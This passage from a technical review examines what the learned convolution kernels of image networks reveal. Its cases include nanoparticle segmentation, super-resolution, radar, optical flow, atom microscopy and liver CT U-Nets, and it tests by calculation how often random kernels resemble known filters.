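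They concluded that simpler methods may be enough for images like theirs, where particles stand out by contrast. This does not hold for every material. In *Maybe you don't need a U-Net* (2025), adding features from a large pretrained network to hand-designed ones clearly improved the segmentation of several materials, including a steel with two phases to tell apart.

### Why large particles came out as rings

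Before using the U-Net, Horwath and colleagues tried an encoder and decoder without skip connections. This network found small particles but missed the centres of large ones, which came out as rings. They suspected that it was detecting edges and did not distinguish the flat interior of a large particle from background.

A strip of pixels across a dark particle five pixels wide shows how this happens. The outputs omit the two end positions.

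| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 9, 9, 9, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 9, 9, 9 |
| After [1, −2, 1] | 0, −5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 5, −5, 0 |
| After averaging three pixels | 9, 7.3, 5.7, 4, 4, 4, 5.7, 7.3, 9 |

Marking every value above 2 in the second row selects only the first and last pixels of the particle, which makes a ring in two dimensions. A particle two pixels wide would be fully marked because its two edges touch. Marking every value below 6.5 in the third row selects all five pixels, but that threshold fails if the illumination varies across the image. Larger kernels and the U-Net both eliminated the rings.

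A ring can still get a good score. The next table gives the scores for a round particle with a radius of 20 pixels.

| Prediction | Precision | Recall | F1 | Error in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius one pixel too small | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −10% |
| Radius one pixel too large | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | +10% |
| Ring with a hole half as wide as the particle | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | −25% |

Toulkeridou, Li and colleagues (2026) review the field in *The evolution of AI from image interpretation toward scientific inference*. They report that U-Nets typically score 0.85 to 0.95 on nanoparticles by overlap measures such as Dice, which equals F1 for two classes. The ring's score would fall inside that range. They warn that high scores do not guarantee a meaningful interpretation, because small errors at the outline can distort measurements of area, curvature and crystal facets.

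Some networks segment particles without relying on edges. Sytwu, Groschner and Scott (2022), in *Understanding the Influence of Receptive Field and Network Complexity*, trained small U-Nets on hand-labelled gold particles. They varied the receptive field by changing the size of the pooling squares, which have no weights, so the number of weights stayed the same. For particles 20 nanometres wide at low magnification, a network with a field of only 5.5 nanometres had a Dice score of 0.974, slightly higher than the 0.963 of a network with a field of 48.7 nanometres. At the centre of such a particle the smaller field contains no edge, so the network must have used something else there, most likely darkness.

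At high magnification, the rows of atoms in a gold crystal show up as fine stripes, and the particles are only slightly darker than the background. In these images, widening the receptive field from 0.95 to 8.4 nanometres raised the score from 0.727 to 0.783. The networks with small fields mostly missed the same regions as a conventional method that detects only the stripes. Sytwu and colleagues concluded that the small-field networks had learned to find stripes, and that a wider field let networks use differences in overall brightness as well. A network can therefore produce a clean outline by detecting texture or darkness.

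### A convincing mask from maps of background noise

The other failure that Horwath and colleagues describe is harder to notice. When they trained the same U-Net repeatedly on the same 1024-pixel images, some runs produced blurred edges and others almost perfect particles. In one network with a convincing output, they looked at the two response maps just before the softmax, one for each class. Both maps showed only patterns of noise in the background and no features of particles.

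The softmax formula explains how this is possible. If the two scores at a pixel are z_p for particle and z_b for background, the particle probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(z_b − z_p))

The particle probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose the particle map is zero everywhere, while the background map is 5 in the background and 0 inside the particles. The particle probability is then 0.007 in the background and 0.5 inside the particles. On a colour scale stretched to fit that range, the probability map would look like a clean mask. The pixels inside the particles would pass a threshold of 0.4 but not one of 0.7.

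Horwath and colleagues think the maps show that the network had memorised noise and would fail on other experiments. The instability between runs supports this interpretation, but the maps alone are weaker evidence for it than the researchers suggest. With two classes, recognising background is a legitimate way to find particles, and the speckle of the supporting film may be a reliable cue. Adding the same image to both maps would change how each one looks without changing the output, so it is better to display the difference z_p − z_b. Testing whether the network generalises requires images from another experiment.

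Horwath and colleagues also averaged 40 consecutive frames, which makes the particles easier for people to see and should reduce independent noise about sixfold. A network trained on single frames did worse on the averaged images. They attribute this to imaging artefacts that the noise had hidden, but a network that had learned to recognise background by its noise would fail in the same way.

### Labels made by filters

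The labelling procedure used Gaussian and Sobel filters, thresholds, and morphological operations, which grow or shrink bright regions according to the values of neighbouring pixels. In the paper's illustrated example, a Gaussian filter first smooths the image. Two morphological steps then estimate the background, the procedure subtracts one result from the other, and an automatic threshold turns the difference into a mask. The procedure used the same settings for every image.

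The network's target was therefore the output of a program that blurs images and detects contrast. If the learned kernel resembles a blur combined with an edge or blob filter, the network may have learned what particles look like or how to approximate the program. The heat-flow network nearly always copied the rule behind its numerical training data. A single kernel cannot copy the morphological steps exactly, because they are not weighted sums, but it can approximate them within the limits of its 81 weights. The labelling steps might also contribute to the cross, since Sobel filters work along rows and columns. Precision, recall and F1 cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because they measure agreement with the same program.

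Blur in the kernel doesn't show that the network learned it from the labelling program, because any good detector has to suppress noise. A better test would be to retrain the network on labels made with a wider Gaussian. If the kernel's blur widened too, it would depend on the program's. Training on labels from a different method would also help. Horwath and colleagues found that active contours, which are curves adjusted to fit an outline, gave more precise labels but needed an initial guess and probably more time.

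Networks learn labelling habits. In an experiment on cell images in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), one group of images had outlines that were deliberately too wide. At the strongest setting, the two groups' Dice scores differed by 2.07 percentage points against clean masks but only 1.63 points against the biased ones, so scoring with the biased masks hid about a fifth of the gap.

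Hand-drawn labels also contain errors, so a score based on them can penalise a correct detection. In *Improving U-Net Confidence on TEM Image Data*, Ochoa, Xu and Wang (2025) trained networks to find the boundaries between crystal grains in uranium dioxide, a nuclear fuel. F1 never rose above about 0.75 for any network design. The networks marked some visible boundaries that the person labelling the images had missed, and each one counted as an error. The best networks found 64% more grains than a plain U-Net and about 300 more than the human labels contained, though the higher count does not prove that every extra grain is real.

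### Later readings of microscopy and materials networks

Ochoa and colleagues also provide evidence about where boundary detection happens in the network. They took an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, froze its weights, then unfroze more and more of its blocks. F1 rose most steeply when the first one or two blocks became trainable, which suggests that photographs and electron micrographs differ mainly in fine local structure. This fits the claim by Horwath and colleagues that early layers learn the important features. But the network gave confident predictions only when deeper blocks, up to the fifth, were also trainable.

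Some researchers still display kernels. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) presents synthetic images that strongly activate kernels in a classifier of bacterial colonies. The paper covers only the first two kernels of each layer to keep the analysis simple, and these may not be typical of the rest.

*Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (Lan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead calculated how much a small change in each input pixel would alter a chosen output pixel, using a network that predicts how grains in a metal grow. The network's training targets came from a physical simulation, not a labelling program. The resulting sensitivity maps were nearly identical for all output pixels inside grains. At grain boundaries the maps were narrow and stretched along the boundary, and where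 several grains met they were broader.

In a network with a single kernel and no nonlinearity, such as the heat-flow network, this map would be the kernel itself and so the same at every position. The changing shape shows that the network treats boundaries differently from grain interiors, which displaying its kernels would not reveal directly. Lan and colleagues suggest that the stretched maps capture the boundary's curvature, which drives its motion. But the maps show only which pixels matter, not what the network calculates from them, so a network that averaged along the boundary might produce similar maps.

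The evidence on distance is stronger. The theoretical receptive field was 35 pixels wide, but the part that mattered was only about 12 pixels across. That part grew when the network had to predict further ahead and where the metal was hotter and boundaries moved faster. As networks got deeper, it levelled off at a size that depended on the length of the prediction step, as it should if the physics sets the limit.

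In *Evolutionary Design of Interpretable Spatial Descriptors for Structure-Property Relationship Discovery*, Raghavan and Kalinin (2026) studied networks that predict a measured curve from a small patch of a microscope image. They estimated how much each pixel contributed to the prediction in a ferroelectric material, which has regions of different electrical polarisation. Most of the signal came from the centre of the patch, and other patterns were associated with nearby walls between the regions. They also tested whether image features and contribution maps varied together, but did not claim a general link because the result changed substantially between splits of the data.

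They then tried another way to build an interpretable model. A search procedure divides each patch into regions and keeps only the average, minimum or maximum brightness of each. A separate model makes its prediction from those few numbers. Because each input is a known measurement of a known region, nobody has to guess what it detects by looking at a picture.

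## Super-resolution, radar and optical flow: what first-layer kernels look like

Horwath and colleagues reduced their network to a single kernel to study it. Most image-to-image networks have many kernels in the first layer alone. In some networks, these kernels look like edges and blurs, as people often expect and as they do in classifiers such as AlexNet, but in others that work well, they are mostly noise.

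### SRCNN and its training data

A super-resolution network turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. *Image Super-Resolution Using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Dong, Loy and colleagues, 2015) describes an early example, SRCNN. It first enlarges the image by bicubic interpolation, a standard method that fills in the missing pixels smoothly, and then uses three layers to restore detail. In most of the experiments, these layers process only brightness.

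| Layer | Kernels | Size | Weights | Intended role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then ReLU | 64 | 9 by 9 | 5,184 | Describe each patch of the blurry image |
| 2, then ReLU | 32 | 1 by 1 | 2,048 | Convert this into a description of a sharp patch |
| 3 | 1 | 5 by 5 | 800 | Combine neighbouring patches into an image |

The roles come from an analogy with an older method, and nothing in the training enforces them.

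Dong and colleagues labelled eight of the 64 first-layer kernels in a network trained to enlarge images threefold: five as edge detectors for different directions, two as "Laplacian/Gaussian" and one as a texture extractor. Their example first-layer response maps show different structures, such as edges in different directions, while the second-layer maps differ mainly in intensity. This is unsurprising because the second layer's 1-by-1 kernels only mix the values at one position.

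"Laplacian/Gaussian" is an awkward label because a Laplacian removes flat brightness and a Gaussian keeps it. SRCNN outputs a whole image rather than a correction, so at least one of the 64 kernels must have a nonzero sum. If all of them summed to zero, a dark flat image and a bright one would produce the same response maps and the same output. Summing each kernel's weights would show which ones carry the brightness, which can't be determined from the names.

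In *Learning a Deep Convolutional Network for Image Super-Resolution*, an earlier paper on the same network, Dong, Loy and colleagues showed kernels trained on 91 photographs. They gave them names similar to those in the later paper, but also found several "dead" kernels, with nearly all weights close to zero, and guessed that patterns might emerge in some of these with longer training. The later paper used 395,909 photographs and describes no dead kernels. The two papers' figures don't show whether the extra data made the difference, because the earlier one shows a network for twofold enlargement and the later one a network for threefold.

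The dead kernels probably never grew. All weights started at random values with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the published training rule has no weight decay that could have shrunk them later. ReLU can also stop a kernel from learning if the kernel's output is negative for every patch. ReLU then turns every output into zero, and the gradient is zero too, so training doesn't change the weights. *Accelerating the Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Network* (2016), which describes a faster successor, replaced ReLU with a version that lets scaled-down negative values through, mainly to avoid this problem.

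*Self-Tuned Deep Super Resolution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2015) gives better evidence on training data. Wang and colleagues trained a different network, also with 64 first-layer kernels of 9 by 9 weights, on the same 91 photographs. Without data augmentation, the kernels had hardly any recognisable structure. With random shifts, rotations and resizing, they became clear edge and curve detectors and more complicated textures, and almost none were weak. The score rose from 35.01 to 36.43 decibels, about 28% less squared error. Wang and colleagues judged the kernels by eye, and a single pair of figures doesn't show how much kernels vary from run to run, but the networks trained with and without augmentation had the same design.

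Dong and colleagues' colour experiments also suggest that the training data affect which kernels a network learns. They split each image into a brightness channel and two colour channels, which are blurrier and so lose less detail when the image shrinks. When they trained first on the colour channels alone, only a few kernels became active. Training first on brightness activated more, but the kernel slices for colour still looked very different from those for brightness.

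### Radar: readable at both ends

*Resource-efficient Deep Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation* (Rock, Roth and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to remove the interference that car radars cause each other. The network's input is a map with distance along one axis and relative speed along the other, on which each object appears as a peak. The values are complex numbers, so the network takes the real and imaginary parts as two channels. Three layers with 16, 8 and 2 output channels produce the cleaned map. The network has 1,584 weights, which equals 9 × (2·16 + 16·8 + 8·2), so all its kernels are three by three.

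Rock and colleagues found varied Gaussian and gradient kernels in the first layer. The gradient kernels measure horizontal, vertical or diagonal differences. In the last layer they found Laplacians. They considered the middle layer hard to interpret because people have an intuition about the network's input and output but not about the channels in between. The first layer is readable for the same reason as AlexNet's. A last-layer slice contributes directly to the network's output, which is a known quantity, and a single isolated value in the slice's input channel adds a mirrored copy of the slice to that output. The last layer is only half readable, though, because one still has to find out what the input channel contains.

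*Accelerating the Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Network* compares the last layer of its network to a first layer. The last layer enlarges the image by adding weighted copies of 9-by-9 kernels to the output. If the network ran backwards, it would shrink an image, and this layer would come first. Its learned kernels look very similar to SRCNN's first-layer kernels.

Reading some of the radar network's kernels as Gaussians is fairly safe, because all their weights have the same sign and the largest is in the middle. Reading others as Laplacians is less certain. The figure scales the kernels to a common range, so it is hard to distinguish [−1, 2, −1], which removes a flat background, from [−1, 3, −1], which keeps the background and sharpens what is on it. The Laplacian sign pattern could also arise by chance. If signs were random, the centre weight would have the opposite sign to its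 four nearest neighbours in one kernel out of 16 on average, and the last layer has 16 slices. Rock and colleagues point to examples of each type but don't count them.

Radar software usually multiplies the signal by a window that fades out at both ends before applying the Fourier transform that produces such a map. With the common Hann window, an object exactly on a grid point appears along each axis as −¼, ½, −¼, times a constant. If this radar used a similar window, a last-layer kernel with a strong centre and neighbours of the opposite sign could be drawing an object rather than sharpening edges.

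The response maps are better evidence of what the network does with interference. Rock and colleagues compared maps for the same measurement with and without interference, using one colour scale for each pair. All the first-layer maps had strong values at the objects, but some contained much more interference than others. Some of these showed mainly diagonal patterns and others unstructured noise. After the second layer, some maps gave objects and interference opposite signs, which would help the last layer separate them. These maps come from a single measurement, and the paper reports no ablation showing that the output depends on those channels.

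### FlowNet: structure after a layer with known channels

Optical flow is the displacement of each pixel between two video frames. In one of the two networks that Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2015) present in *FlowNet*, identical layers process the two frames separately, and a correlation layer then compares the results:

c(x, d) = Σ_i f_i(x) · g_i(x + d)

Here f_i and g_i are the response maps of channel i for the first and second frames, x is a position and d is a displacement. A large value means that the content at x in the first frame resembles the content at x + d in the second. The layer has no weights. It computes this value for 21 by 21 displacements, with one output channel for each.

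The first-layer kernels, 7 by 7 weights each, are noisy and show only coarse gradients. Fischer and colleagues write that these kernels "have not completely converged". The 256 kernels applied to the correlation layer's output have a clearer structure, and different kernels respond most strongly to different directions and distances of motion.

The correlation layer gives every channel a known meaning, so the usual advice that early layers are easier to read fails here. Each of the 256 pictures is a 21 by 21 grid of weights in which each pixel stands for a displacement, not a place in the image. A bright patch to the right of the centre means that good matches to the right raise the response. But the weights alone do not prove that a kernel responds selectively to motion in real video, because a repeating texture such as a fence matches at several displacements at once.

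The network worked despite its noisy kernels. Fischer and colleagues trained it only on artificial scenes of flying chairs, but on the cleaner version of Sintel, a test set made from an animated film, its average error was 7.28 pixels. LDOF, a well-known earlier method, averaged 7.56.

### Atoms in a blurred lattice

In *An unsupervised deep learning algorithm for single-site reconstruction in quantum gas microscopes*, Impertro, Wienand and colleagues (2022) trained a network to determine which sites of a lattice made of laser light hold a caesium atom. The sites are 383.5 nanometres apart, but the microscope's resolution is only about 850 nanometres, so each atom's light spills onto neighbouring sites. An encoder reduces an image of 256 by 256 pixels to one number for each of 16 by 16 sites. A decoder then redraws the image from those numbers, which lets the network learn without labels.

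All eight first-layer kernels are smooth. For the example image, Impertro and colleagues saw no significant transformation in this layer, and most of the kernels produced little output. The blur is a likely reason. Each site is 16 pixels wide, so 850 nanometres correspond to about 35 pixels, while the kernels are 10 pixels wide. Apart from noise, 10 pixels of the image contain little more than a brightness level and a gentle slope in brightness.

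In the encoder's last layer, the kernel slices have a strong centre and nearest neighbours of the opposite sign. Impertro and colleagues interpret this pattern as removing light that spilled over from neighbouring atoms. To see how that could work in one dimension, suppose each atom adds 1 unit of light to its own site and 0.2 to each neighbouring site.

| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Atoms | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
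| Brightness | 0.2, 1, 0.4, 1, 0.2 |
| After [−0.2, 1, −0.2] | 0, 0.88, 0, 0.88, 0 |

By the last layer, one step on the map corresponds to one lattice site, so the interpretation fits the geometry. But the slices act on 64 channels that earlier layers have processed rather than directly on brightness, and Impertro and colleagues did not test the interpretation by changing the kernels.

The researchers did test the decoder. Given a single occupied site, it drew a spot that matched the measured image of an atom in size and shape. Given a block of occupied sites, it drew an image brighter than the sum of the separate spots, which is correct because closely packed atoms in this experiment shine up to 22% more brightly. This is stronger evidence than the shape of a kernel because the inputs were known and the outputs were compared with an independent measurement. However, the decoder is the half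 of the network that the researchers discard after training.

### What makes kernels readable

| Network | First-layer kernels | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 64, 9 by 9 | Edges, blur or Laplacian, texture; some near zero in the earlier version |
| Wang and colleagues, no augmentation | 64, 9 by 9 | Hardly any structure |
| The same, with augmentation | 64, 9 by 9 | Edges, curves, textures |
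| Radar | 16, 3 by 3 | Gradients and blurs |
| FlowNet | 7 by 7 | Noise with coarse gradients |
| Gas microscope | 8, 10 by 10 | Smooth |

The networks in the table differ in too many ways for us to tell from it what causes the differences in their kernels. Augmentation is the only factor that any of these studies changed within one design while measuring the effect on the kernels. The effects of the other factors are inferred, some with good theoretical support.

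Training can only shape the parts of a kernel that affect the output. If the inputs contain little rapid variation, the rapidly varying part of a kernel has little effect, so training leaves it close to its initial values. The heat-flow runs with still walls were an extreme case. Photographs contain all frequencies, but a wave's power falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so waves eight times shorter have about 1/64 of the power. SRCNN's input has even less fine detail because waves shorter than about six pixels are mostly missing after threefold enlargement.

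How an undetermined part of a kernel looks therefore depends on the starting weights. SRCNN's were tiny, so the parts that training left unchanged stayed nearly invisible. Larger starting weights would have left visible noise on kernels that worked equally well. This may explain FlowNet's first layer. It is a different explanation from incomplete training, because this kind of noise could persist even if training continued for a very long time.

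Weight decay should remove such leftovers, because weights that do nothing useful fade away. Input noise has a similar effect. For a single kernel w that predicts a target t from a patch x, adding independent noise n with variance σ² to every pixel changes the average squared error to

E[(t − w·(x + n))²] = E[(t − w·x)²] + σ²·Σw²

The last term penalises large weights, as weight decay does. Fischer and colleagues added noise during training, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04. The average variance was only about 0.0005, so the penalty may have been too weak to clean up the kernels. Noise that neighbouring pixels share can instead add patterns to a kernel, as it may have done in the nanoparticle network.

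The suggestions about longer training, for SRCNN's dead kernels and FlowNet's noisy ones, are both guesses. Saving the kernels at regular intervals during training would test both. Dong and colleagues found that deeper versions of SRCNN could end up with less varied kernels even after long training, which is some evidence that time alone is not enough.

Kernel size affects what people can recognise. A 9-by-9 kernel is large enough to show a curve or a texture, but its 81 weights also leave room for noise. A 3-by-3 kernel nearly always resembles some familiar filter, so the radar kernels' tidy appearance is weaker evidence than it seems. Dong and colleagues found that 11-by-11 kernels scored slightly higher than 9-by-9 ones, but did not compare how readable they were.

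The task probably matters as well. Enlarging a photograph mostly damages edges and texture, so a super-resolution network benefits directly from detecting them. A network that matches patches between two frames gains less from any particular kernel, because identical patches give identical responses to every kernel, including a random one. Dong and colleagues' colour experiments fit this explanation, but nobody has trained one first layer on both tasks to check it.

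### Kernels with a form fixed in advance

Some recent restoration networks leave less of this to training. *SHFormer* (Ramanarayanan, Rahul G. S. and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs MRI scans from incomplete measurements and aims to recover more of the fine detail that, according to the paper, similar networks tend to smooth away. Part of the network predicts low-pass kernels for each input, which vary by position and channel group, and converts them to high-pass kernels before applying them. There is therefore no fixed set of kernels to display, much as when researchers read a whole denoiser as a different filter at every pixel.

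A common way to make such a conversion is to force the low-pass weights to be positive and sum to one, then subtract them from the kernel that leaves its input unchanged. For example, [0, 1, 0] minus [¼, ½, ¼] gives [−¼, ½, −¼]. The result sums to zero even before training, so its familiar shape, like that of PDE-Net's constrained kernels, comes from the constraint rather than from learning. Only features that the constraint leaves open, such as a preferred direction, can be evidence of what the network learned.

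Other constraints affect a kernel's strength instead. Yang, Ratti and Guo (2026), in *A geometry-based deep equilibrium model for image restoration under multiplicative Gamma noise*, build each kernel k from fixed cosine patterns b_r with learned weights w_r:

k = Σ_r w_r·b_r / ‖w‖

Dividing by ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared w_r, gives every kernel the same strength, so none can be dead in SRCNN's sense, even if it is not useful to the network. The division does not force a kernel to sum to zero, though leaving out the constant pattern would. Yang and colleagues also include fixed difference operators that measure slopes and curvature, so the network responds to edges from the start and training only adjusts how it uses those responses.

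Testing whether free training would produce high-pass kernels would require removing the constraint, training the same network several times and adding up each kernel's weights. Comparing the scores of the two versions would not be enough. A better score for the constrained network would show that high-pass kernels are useful for the task, but it might have done better because free training fails to find them.

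## Medical and cell segmentation: sorting thousands of small kernels by resemblance

A person can name the 64 kernels in SRCNN's first layer by eye, but a deeper layer with 32 input and 32 output channels has 1,024 kernel slices, and a U-Net has many layers. In *Identification of Kernels in a Convolutional Neural Network*, Actor, Fuentes and Rivière used a program to sort the slices of a U-Net that outlines the liver in CT scans. They wanted to know whether the network had learned the finite-difference stencils of an older segmentation method, and it mostly had not. Such sorting needs a comparison with random kernels, because small random kernels resemble known filters surprisingly often.

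### The level set equation as a network

The older method starts from a rough outline and moves it until it fits the organ. It stores the outline indirectly, as the line where a function u, defined over the whole image, equals zero. If u is positive inside the outline, raising u moves the outline outward. The level set equation determines how u changes:

∂u/∂t = γ·∇g·∇u + g·(α + β·κ)·|∇u|

Here ∇u is the slope of u in each direction, |∇u| is its steepness and κ is the curvature of the outline. The function g is computed from the image and is usually close to zero at strong edges, which stops the outline there. The constants α, β and γ set the strength of growth, smoothing and attraction to edges.

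As with heat flow, a program can solve the equation on a grid with finite-difference stencils as kernels. For each slope, it can use the right neighbour, with the kernel [0, −1, 1], or the left one, with [1, −1, 0]. Using the wrong side can make errors grow, so an "upwind" scheme uses only the side that the change is coming from. For a growing outline, that is the side where u is higher. ReLU selects this side because it keeps a positive difference and sets a negative one to zero. The program multiplies the result by the speed and the time step, then adds it to u. In a network, each time step is a layer that computes a correction to its input.

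The table shows one step in one dimension, with a speed and time step of 1. All rows after the first omit the end positions.

| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| u | −1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, −1 |
| Right neighbour minus middle, after ReLU | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Left neighbour minus middle, after ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Sum (steepness) | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| u after the step | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 |

The stretch where u is positive has grown from three pixels to five.

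A trained network with convolutions and ReLU need not be solving an equation like this one, even though a program that solves it uses both, with kernels that sum to zero. The equation also requires multiplying g by the steepness and dividing to calculate the curvature, which ordinary convolution layers don't do directly.

Actor and colleagues built a "level set network" with five time steps that learned most of its kernels in training. They compared it with their U-Net and with ITK-SNAP, a program that solves the level set equation after a person spends up to ten minutes adjusting the settings. On unseen scans, the average Dice scores were 0.511 for the level set network, 0.640 for ITK-SNAP and 0.903 for the U-Net. The level set network failed almost completely on one of the five splits of the data, and without that split its average was 0.638. The paper reports 0.604 for ITK-SNAP on the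 same four splits, but the individual scores average 0.677.

Actor and colleagues took the U-Net's lead over the level set network as a sign that finite-difference kernels alone do not explain the U-Net's accuracy. The kernels themselves are more direct evidence than this comparison, which is weak because the level set network could learn other kernels and because limits on computing time restricted its number of steps and its training.

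### Clusters in the encoder and decoder

Actor and colleagues wrote the nine weights of each three-by-three slice as a vector, which makes every slice a point in nine-dimensional space. They then divided the points into three clusters with k-means, an algorithm that picks three centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats the last two steps. To display the result, they projected the points onto the two directions in which the points varied most and marked where known filters would lie, including the identity kernel, which leaves its input unchanged, the Laplacian, edge detectors, blurs and a sharpening filter.

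In nearly all encoder layers, the slices formed one cloud without distinct groups. Patterns emerged in the decoder and became stronger towards the output, but even there the slices did not separate cleanly. Many decoder slices lay away from all the known filters, and there was no clear cluster around the horizontal or vertical edge kernels. In an earlier poster on this work, *What Do Neural Networks Learn?*, Actor, Rivière and Fuentes were more optimistic, reporting that the kernels "roughly cluster" around known filters.

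Like the noise in FlowNet's first-layer kernels, the encoder's cloud may be largely left over from the random starting weights, which came from a normal distribution and would also form a single round cloud. Plotting the starting weights next to the trained ones would show how much training changed each layer. The decoder's patterns are more likely to come from training, since random starting weights would not produce them.

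The method also has three weaknesses that affect both halves of the network:

- K-means always returns three clusters, even from one round cloud.
- Two slices that look close in the flattened plot may differ in the other seven dimensions.
- Ordinary distance mixes up shape and strength. A Sobel kernel scaled down to a fifth is 2.8 units from the full Sobel kernel but only 1.2 from the identity kernel.

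The strength of a slice is also partly arbitrary. Making a channel ten times stronger and dividing the next layer's slices for that channel by ten doesn't change a ReLU network's output, but it moves those slices much closer to zero in the plot.

Actor and colleagues also compared kernels by their effect on an image. Convolution with a kernel is equivalent to multiplying the image's pixels by a large matrix, whose singular values measure how strongly it amplifies different patterns. The team assigned each slice to the filter with the most similar list of singular values, or labelled it "indeterminate" if none was close enough.

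However, the list does not record which pattern each value belongs to. The Laplacian with rows 0 1 0, 1 −4 1, 0 1 0 therefore has exactly the same singular values as the blur with rows 0 1 0, 1 4 1, 0 1 0. Changing the sign of every other pixel, as on a checkerboard, before and after the convolution turns one kernel into the negative of the other, and these sign changes do not affect the singular values. Clustering kernels by their frequency response, as some turbulence researchers do, would separate the two.

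### What a single slice contributes

As in AlexNet's second layer, what a deep slice calculates depends on its input channel, so even a perfect match with a Sobel kernel would not make it an edge detector. If that channel already marks edges, an edge-like slice calculates something else:

| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Image | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After [−1, 0, 1] in the first layer | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
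| After [−1, 0, 1] in the second layer | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The final response is positive on one side of the edge and negative on the other, as with a Laplacian. The two kernels combined are equivalent to [1, 0, −2, 0, 1].

Summing the slices dilutes this result further. If 32 slices contribute equally strong and unrelated signals, each accounts for only about 3% of the variance of the sum. Slices can also cancel each other, or together form a detector that none of them resembles. For example, if two input channels carry the same map, the slices [0, 1, 1] and [−1, −1, 0] add up to the edge kernel [−1, 0, 1], although each slice alone only averages two pixels, and the second also reverses the sign.

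Counting edge-like slices therefore cannot show how many edge detectors a layer has. Identifying the detectors requires examining all the slices of each output channel together with their input maps, or testing the channel on images with known content.

### How many random kernels match a known filter

The cosine of the angle between two kernels, treated as vectors, compares their shapes and ignores their strength. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding weights, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for the same shape, −1 for the same shape with opposite signs and 0 for perpendicular vectors. Suppose a researcher counts a kernel as matching a filter whenever their cosine is above 0.6 or below −0.6. At 0.6, the filter accounts for only 36% of the kernel's total squared weight, so this threshold is less strict than it may sound.

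If a kernel has n independent weights from the same normal distribution with mean zero, its cosine t with any fixed filter has a probability density proportional to (1 − t²)^((n−3)/2). For nine weights the exponent is 3, so

P(|t| > 0.6) = ∫₀.₆¹ (1 − t²)³ dt / ∫₀¹ (1 − t²)³ dt

The integral of (1 − t²)³ is t − t³ + 3t⁵/5 − t⁷/7, which equals 0.45714 at t = 1 and 0.42666 at t = 0.6. The probability is therefore

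(0.45714 − 0.42666) / 0.45714 = 0.067

About one random kernel in 15 matches any given filter. For ten filters treated as independent, the probability of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

So half of all random kernels would get a name if the filters matched independently, but filters in real lists do not. A three-by-three Gaussian blur and a plain average have a cosine of 0.89, so they match many of the same kernels, which lowers the share that get a name. Filters at right angles to each other have fewer matches in common, which raises it.

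| Kernel size | Required cosine, either sign | Matches one filter | Matches at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.6 | 6.7% | 50% |
| 3 by 3 | 0.8 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 3 by 3 | 0.9 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 5 by 5 | 0.6 | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 7 by 7 | 0.6 | 0.0004% | 0.004% |

Actor and colleagues did not use a cosine threshold, so the 50% figure is not an error rate for their results. But their slices also have only nine weights, and they did not report how many random kernels their methods would match to a filter.

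### Surveys of trained kernels

In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared trained kernels with random ones. They collected about 1.46 billion three-by-three slices from 647 trained networks. More than half of the networks classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The rest include image-to-image networks, such as U-Nets for lung scans and networks for super-resolution, depth estimation and turning pictures of horses into pictures of zebras.

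For each layer, they calculated nine perpendicular patterns from which every slice can be built, and the share aᵢ of the total variation that each pattern explains. They then summarised the shares in a single number:

H = −Σ aᵢ·log₁₀ aᵢ

H is about 0.95 for a large layer of random kernels, where every pattern explains about one ninth of the variation, and 0 if all slices are scaled copies of one pattern. Trained layers averaged 0.69, which corresponds to an even spread over about five patterns, so trained kernels as a group are clearly not random. H fell with depth from 0.75 to 0.5.

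However, this makes chance matches more likely. In five dimensions, a random direction has a 21% chance of matching a given filter at the 0.6 threshold, provided the filter lies within those five dimensions. A fair control would draw random kernels with the same average and the same correlations between weights as the trained layer, then count how many match. Only a higher count in the trained layer would be evidence that training favours the named shapes.

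The mix of shapes varied little between tasks or types of image. The clearest exceptions were discriminators, networks trained to tell generated images from real ones, whose kernels looked almost random. Medical networks also stood out because many of their slices were close to zero through most of the network. Across all layers, on average, 12% of slices were near zero, and in about one layer in ten, more than half were.

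If networks that segment lungs and networks that redraw horses have similar mixes of shapes, we can learn little from the mix about what either kind detects. Segmentation networks differed from one another mostly in their deeper layers, which fits the contrast between encoder and decoder in the liver U-Net. But a simpler explanation is that many segmentation networks use a classifier as their encoder, which would make their early layers alike.

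The evidence for recurring shapes is stronger in larger kernels, particularly those in depthwise layers. Each kernel in a depthwise layer acts on a single channel, and a following layer of 1-by-1 kernels mixes the channels. Each depthwise kernel's output is therefore not immediately added to many others, although its input is still a processed channel. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) found recognisable shapes in depthwise kernels at every depth, while ordinary kernels appeared structureless. All the networks were ImageNet classifiers.

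They trained a small network to compress each kernel into one number and reconstruct it, which produced a continuous range of typical shapes. They labelled the main parts of this range by hand as bright or dark centres, crosses, and first or second derivatives. In a small version of the classifier ConvNeXt V2, 97% of the seven-by-seven kernels had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with at least one of 10,000 shapes sampled from the range. In another classifier, ConvMixer, only 57% did. Fewer than one in 5,000 kernels with independent random weights would match any of the 10,000 shapes this closely, so chance does not explain these results. Blurred random kernels would be a harder test, because smoothness alone makes simple shapes more common.

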